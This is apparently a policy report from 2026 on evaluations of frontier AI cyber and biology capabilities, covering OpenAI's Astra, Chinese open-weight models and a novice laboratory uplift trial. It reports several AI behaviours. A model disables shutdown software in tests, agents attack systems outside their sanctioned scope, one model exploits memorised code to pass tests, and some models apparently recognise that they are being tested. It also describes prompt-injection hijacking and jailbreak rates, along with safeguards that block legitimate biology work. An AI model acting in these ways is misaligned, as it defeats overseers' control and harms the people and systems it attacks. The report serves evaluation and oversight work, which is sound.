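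OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes that month's slowdown to both the threshold and the July incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

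OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classified Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI had used benchmarks and expert trials, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described at length two days later. The benchmarks showed a large improvement but were poor evidence for the Critical threshold. OpenAI had already retired two of the tests it used for High because the best models had saturated them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

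Part of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-day flaws during the test.

The expert trials matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack that took control of a computer through a browser, but the specialists found that the browser version it had used lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary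 user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Outside testers were more reserved. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI systems, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but not to successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51%.

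Under a strict reading of the threshold, Astra could have stayed at High. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular saw no success against a target it considered fully hardened. The classification was therefore a matter of expert judgement, and OpenAI resolved the doubt by choosing the stricter level. That was sensible, because an overly strict classification is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

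OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A Critical rating allowed release only if OpenAI showed that its safeguards were strong enough. The company restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. When tested with requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring were meant to catch what the model let through. OpenAI also expected false alarms, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

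OpenAI also relied on judgement in deciding to release the model. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not publish a refusal rate that the model had to reach.

Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI mainly restricted what most users could do with Astra. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model, but it depends on software that can distinguish hacking requests from ordinary programming. Anthropic's approach depends less on such filters and more on choosing trustworthy users.

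### Attacks that nobody asked for

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do when someone directs it. UK AISI also tested what Astra would do without that direction, and published the result on 28 September. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and gave the model a security task of limited scope in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

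This evaluation measured propensity, so its result would not affect a rating under OpenAI's capability threshold. A model that can break into hardened systems is Critical whether or not it stays within its instructions. OpenAI's wider policy does require safeguards for a Critical model to cover unauthorised actions by the model itself. But OpenAI's own tests had given a very different impression. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date".

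Both sets of results can be correct, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on the situation. Astra had learned to respect limits in settings like those OpenAI tested, but it did not respect them as consistently in the institute's simulation. OpenAI updated its system card on 9 September to stress that observing no failures in some settings does not show that a model is reliable in others.

The 29.2% also reflects skill as well as inclination, because it counts completed attacks and a more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval. The institute considered the main limitation to be that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

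Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack. Evaluators therefore have to contain a model while they test its dangerous abilities.

### A harder range

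Zero Energy, a newer range, addressed some of the weaknesses of "The Last Ones". UK AISI spent five months building it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automatic protection on its machines. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

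AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

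These numbers are much easier to interpret than those for "The Last Ones". The lower 95% confidence limits on the two successful models' success rates are about 74% and 72%. In the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, even two failures against eleven successes would occur by chance only one time in 78 if the models were equally good. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the cost would deter few attackers.

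The test also supports OpenAI's decision in September. Given only a goal, the models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built tools as they went, which is close to the second condition for Critical. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute's findings support the rating for both models. OpenAI had made that decision three months earlier on less evidence, and waiting for this kind of confirmation would have been poor policy.

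The range was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had no security team to notice or respond to the attack, and the institute had turned off a Windows protection that did not work in the simulated setting. Help Net Security reported that a setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although without login details, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

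### Thresholds that their authors can change

The Astra case is good evidence in favor of thresholds set by companies. OpenAI had written down which capabilities would concern it almost three years before a model came close to having them, and it restricted work on that model within days. A regulator could hardly have acted so quickly, and would have had to learn from OpenAI what the model could do. Publishing thresholds also lets outsiders check the company's conduct against them. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, allowed them to ask whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems.

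It is a problem that the same company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The company can also change the threshold or the consequences of reaching it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

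A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, a developer with weaker safeguards may release the same dangerous capability a few months later. Policies written in 2023 also contained guesses that deserved correction, and a company that could never revise its tests would still be relying on benchmarks that every new model saturates.

But replacing an outdated test is very different from removing the consequence of failing it. A promise to pause matters most when competition is close, because a company then has the strongest reason to continue, and the revised policy lets it continue in that case. Anthropic's argument supports a rule that also binds its competitors, which no company can impose on its own. Outsiders can at least ask for advance notice of such changes and a published explanation, so that a company cannot quietly lower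 a requirement just as a model is about to fail it.

A developer's threshold would restrict only its own models, even if the developer never weakened it. Haigh expects open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

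## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Several leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so foreign governments can test them without the developers' consent. CAISI, the American testing body, downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and runs them on its own cloud servers. The developers cannot end this access, attach conditions to it or cut findings from the report.

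CAISI also has to test models without help from the developer's engineers. It uses the developer's publicly recommended settings, which can affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had published. CAISI repeats a few of the developer's published tests, since a large difference from the developer's results would point to a mistake in the setup.

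### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI began with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

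According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, which houses CAISI, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. NIST also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

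CAISI then tested the models against two attacks, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model answers when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

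The hijacking result should worry companies that use DeepSeek's models, because any outsider who can send them an email can attempt the attack. The jailbreak result matters mainly to businesses that offer a model to the public, since a skilled criminal can remove an open-weight model's refusals without a jailbreak.

The last set of tests used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS, and the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. The language of the question can strongly affect such results. Later that year, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

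### How test scores become a lag in months

CAISI's 2026 reports combine results from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability. The method, item response theory, comes from student testing, where examiners use right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

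On this scale, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI measures the lag by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

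The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's ability on every kind of task, and V4 Pro does not fit that assumption well. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92%. On PortBench, a private programming test built by CAISI, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The lag therefore depends on which benchmarks are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

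*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by UK AISI, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking alone. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and looked for older closed models with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute's headline figure of 4 to 7 months comes from these two comparisons.

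| Chinese model | Tester and tasks | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
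| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the leading models on that test. UK AISI regards the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long task. There are more short tasks, 70 in all, but only 8 are at expert level.

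The institute's internal tests of models from 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The gap may be even narrower, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The institute warns readers not to infer anything about other capabilities from these figures. CAISI's results in the table support that warning, since they show a longer lag for GLM-5.2 across all subjects than for hacking. A government preparing for the use of AI to help make biological weapons would have to measure the lag in biology separately.

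The figures also show only when closed models had the ability that an open model has now. They do not predict when open models will repeat a sudden jump like that of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger Chinese models followed within weeks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the test built on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

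Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because it considered the model so capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, go further, comparing it with Mythos Preview because GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own. They also used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

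Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may come from memory. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, it drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this method would not help it attack a company's private software. Memory cannot explain all of GLM-5.3's results, however, because in a separate test it completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

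### Tests by Chinese evaluators

Chinese evaluators can also work without the developer's help. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 through DeepSeek's public interface. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called the result an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

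CAISI had mostly tested what a model can do and how easily outsiders can misuse it, whereas Fangcun ran 34 tests of whether an agent would exceed its instructions, escape human oversight or improperly influence people. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

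As with the Astra simulation, these results could be misleading if the model recognised the tests, and Fangcun acknowledged that V4.1 Flash often seemed to do so. Testing through a public interface also makes the results harder to repeat, because the developer controls which version is running.

### Whether a government can fairly test a rival's products

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the DeepSeek evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department houses CAISI and administers export controls, so he oversees both the tests and some of the trade restrictions they might justify. An editor's note in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translated American think tank report published by the Chinese site 虎嗅网, argues that claims of a Chinese AI threat are ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China.

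The choice of American models for comparison can change how strong a Chinese model appears. Of the four American models in the DeepSeek evaluation, only gpt-oss was open-weight. On eight benchmarks for which CAISI later published both scores, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six and lost on the two hacking tests, so a headline about the best open-weight model would have favoured China. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so readers could not check the choice.

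In its safeguard tests, CAISI tested American models with the filters that the public versions have, but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters, as a company would receive it. This is a reasonable way to inform a buyer, but part of the measured gap comes from how companies deliver the models. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own filters.

However, simple bias does not easily explain CAISI's later results. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its earlier finding on cost. It reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. It chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick unflattering ones afterwards. UK AISI used its own tasks and found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 in hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 in October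 and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These institutes belong to allied governments, but outsiders can check some of their results. DeepSeek, or any university, can run the same weights on the public benchmarks with the settings that CAISI published. Outsiders cannot repeat private tests such as PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret so that they don't end up in training data.

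Readers also cannot tell from published methods which results a government withheld. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on political content and that some assessments had been blocked. He also complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 has no section on political content, although the AI Action Plan asks for such tests.

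### What the results can inform

Procurement is the easiest use of these tests to justify. A buyer needs to know how a model performs, what it costs and how easily an attacker can hijack it, and can repeat the tests with its own software before signing a contract. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement.

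Export policy needs more information than the size of the lag between American and Chinese models. A six-month gap does not show whether American chip controls caused it, or how much Chinese developers' training on the outputs of American models has affected it. It also does not show how large a lead is enough. Qian put this last question to people in Washington and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

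The lag gives defenders a rough idea of how much time they have to prepare. Price also matters, because an attacker can afford many more attempts with a weaker but cheaper model. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

Governments cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, whatever the test results. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee contrasted AI models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress had funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. Anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

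Faster testing would help companies that have not yet adopted a model. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank whose report the Chinese editor criticised, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. CAISI took 31 days to publish its report on GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered only hacking, so a three-day limit would probably allow only very narrow tests. A week was still fast enough to publish the results before the planned release of K3's weights, but only Moonshot could have responded by keeping the weights private.

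The Chinese government may soon make that decision for some developers. In October its commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models and that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without weights. Such reductions need checking. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a new Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous material from its training data. If more Chinese companies keep their weights private, criminals will find their models harder to misuse, but foreign governments will again need the developer's permission to test them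 thoroughly.

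## A laboratory trial of AI help in biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against its use in making weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required such protections both for models that reached a certain capability threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold. Anthropic later explained that, as its models improved on biology tests, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

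OpenAI made the same choice in July for ChatGPT agent, and again for GPT-5. Its biology threshold, like its cyber thresholds, has a High level, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but treated it as High. Google also added precautions that year, according to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

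This rule reverses the burden of proof, since an inconclusive test is enough to trigger safeguards. It also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because they already bear the cost of safeguards. A company that only has to act on evidence of danger has little reason to look hard for it. The reversal was limited, though, because both companies had to justify leaving out safeguards but released their models without having to justify the launch itself.

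Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI trained its agent to refuse suspicious requests and sent some flagged requests to experts for review. Both companies were acting largely on the results of written tests. That same summer, researchers tried to measure directly what novices could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

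### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use language models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

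Participants had five tasks, which together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The materials were harmless and the tasks did not feed into one another, so nobody produced anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

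The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that protect the public versions, so it measured what the models could contribute rather than whether the safeguards worked. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI tools, and its members could read online forums but not ask questions there. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

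The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

AI developers had a stake in the result, and their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Preregistration and blind assessment also left little opportunity to influence the outcome.

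### What nine successes can exclude

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the internet group had only five successes, so the group with models would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result.

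After the trial, the researchers used the observed success rates to calculate how likely it had been to detect an effect of the models. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

The trial is evidence against the strongest fears about mid-2025 models. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models is roughly 2% to 13%, far below the 40% in the plan. Any help the models gave was not enough for most novices to finish this work in eight weeks.

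The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (if the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range). The estimated probability that access helps at all is about 85%. This is some evidence of a modest benefit, but it depends on treating quite different tasks as comparable.

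The results on partial progress point the same way. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the group with models reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, however, because a person who gives up early in a task misses all its later steps.

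The Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and forecasters with strong records how much uplift would matter. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial makes an effect that large unlikely for the models of mid-2025. But the same kinds of forecaster had expected success rates of 12% and 27% in this trial, so their sense of what novices can do in a laboratory was not very accurate.

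### Why the written tests looked so different

The models in the trial had done extremely well in written testing. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, designed so that a web search would not answer them. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. METR (2026) reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Participants in the trial could use o3 at any time, but this did not enable them to complete the core tasks.

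Models lose part of their advantage when a novice has to operate them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based biology problems as novices without them. But on the virology test, Hindustan Times reports that novices with models scored only 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The study's written tasks had only ten participants, each answering questions over two months.

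The rest of the gap is a problem of external validity, and the usual explanation is tacit skill, which people acquire by watching and practising. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text.

But the results do not fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA depends much more on information, such as which pieces fit together, and it proved much harder than expected. The models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible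 but were wrong". A later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND also found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

If wrong advice was the main obstacle, the finding could go out of date quickly, because better models will make fewer mistakes about DNA sequences. The finding should last longer if the main obstacle was manual skill.

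Some participants may also not have used the models well. All had received four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, which is an obvious way to ask why a sample looks wrong. But people who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Novices may not know enough to spot a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question, in which case more prompting would not help much.

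Participants also had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions. In the cell task, those with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. An attacker could work for longer and ask other people for help, but would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and join the separate steps together, which the trial left out. It is therefore hard to know whether the trial overstates or understates how much models would help a real attacker.

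Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The newest models in this trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both became available after it had started, Opus 4.1 only for the last few sessions.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

In 2026 Anthropic moved from "cannot rule it out" to a positive judgement. Its policy now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

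Anthropic judged in April that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. The company has since treated Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models. It based none of these judgements on a new laboratory trial with novices. The evidence for CB-1 is therefore suggestive but indirect, because a model that saves experts time might still not help beginners, as the 2025 trial showed.

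CB-2 has been harder to judge. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them placed the model below CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Shortly before, Anthropic had reworded the threshold, a change it describes as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text centred on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new text requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. This wording is more specific but also seems harder to meet. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers looks closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

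The most recent decision concerns Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic had teams of specialists work with the model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents, quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which of its ideas were new or important. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

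The low feasibility scores support that conclusion. The time savings are weaker evidence because they are graders' estimates, not a comparison with teams who worked without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite decision. Without an answer, outsiders can judge whether the conclusion sounds reasonable but not whether Anthropic applied a fixed standard.

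Outsiders cannot check much else either, because developers leave out details of the tasks for safety reasons and a handful of experts may provide most of the evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would at least cover what a biology test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision. A trusted third party can go further by examining the model itself before release, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. However, METR's published findings concern AI research, not biology.

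### Whether cheap tests should be enough to trigger safeguards

One view is that developers should restrict a model only after an uplift study shows that it helps people do harm. Written tests are cheap and fast, but the 2025 trial showed that they can be poor predictors of what happens in a laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the most serious warnings rest on "limited evidence and theoretical problems", and points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare. If a high score on a virology test is enough to restrict a model, nearly every new model will qualify, and much of the burden will fall on vaccine scientists.

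Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 but still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Life scientists can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

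Waiting for an uplift study before adding safeguards also carries risks. The trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared almost eight months later, when newer models had replaced the ones it tested. If Anthropic and OpenAI had waited for it, they would have spent those months without the extra safeguards and then had a result that could not rule out a doubling of the odds. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's researchers, concludes that such studies do not fit commercial release schedules and that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* likewise praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

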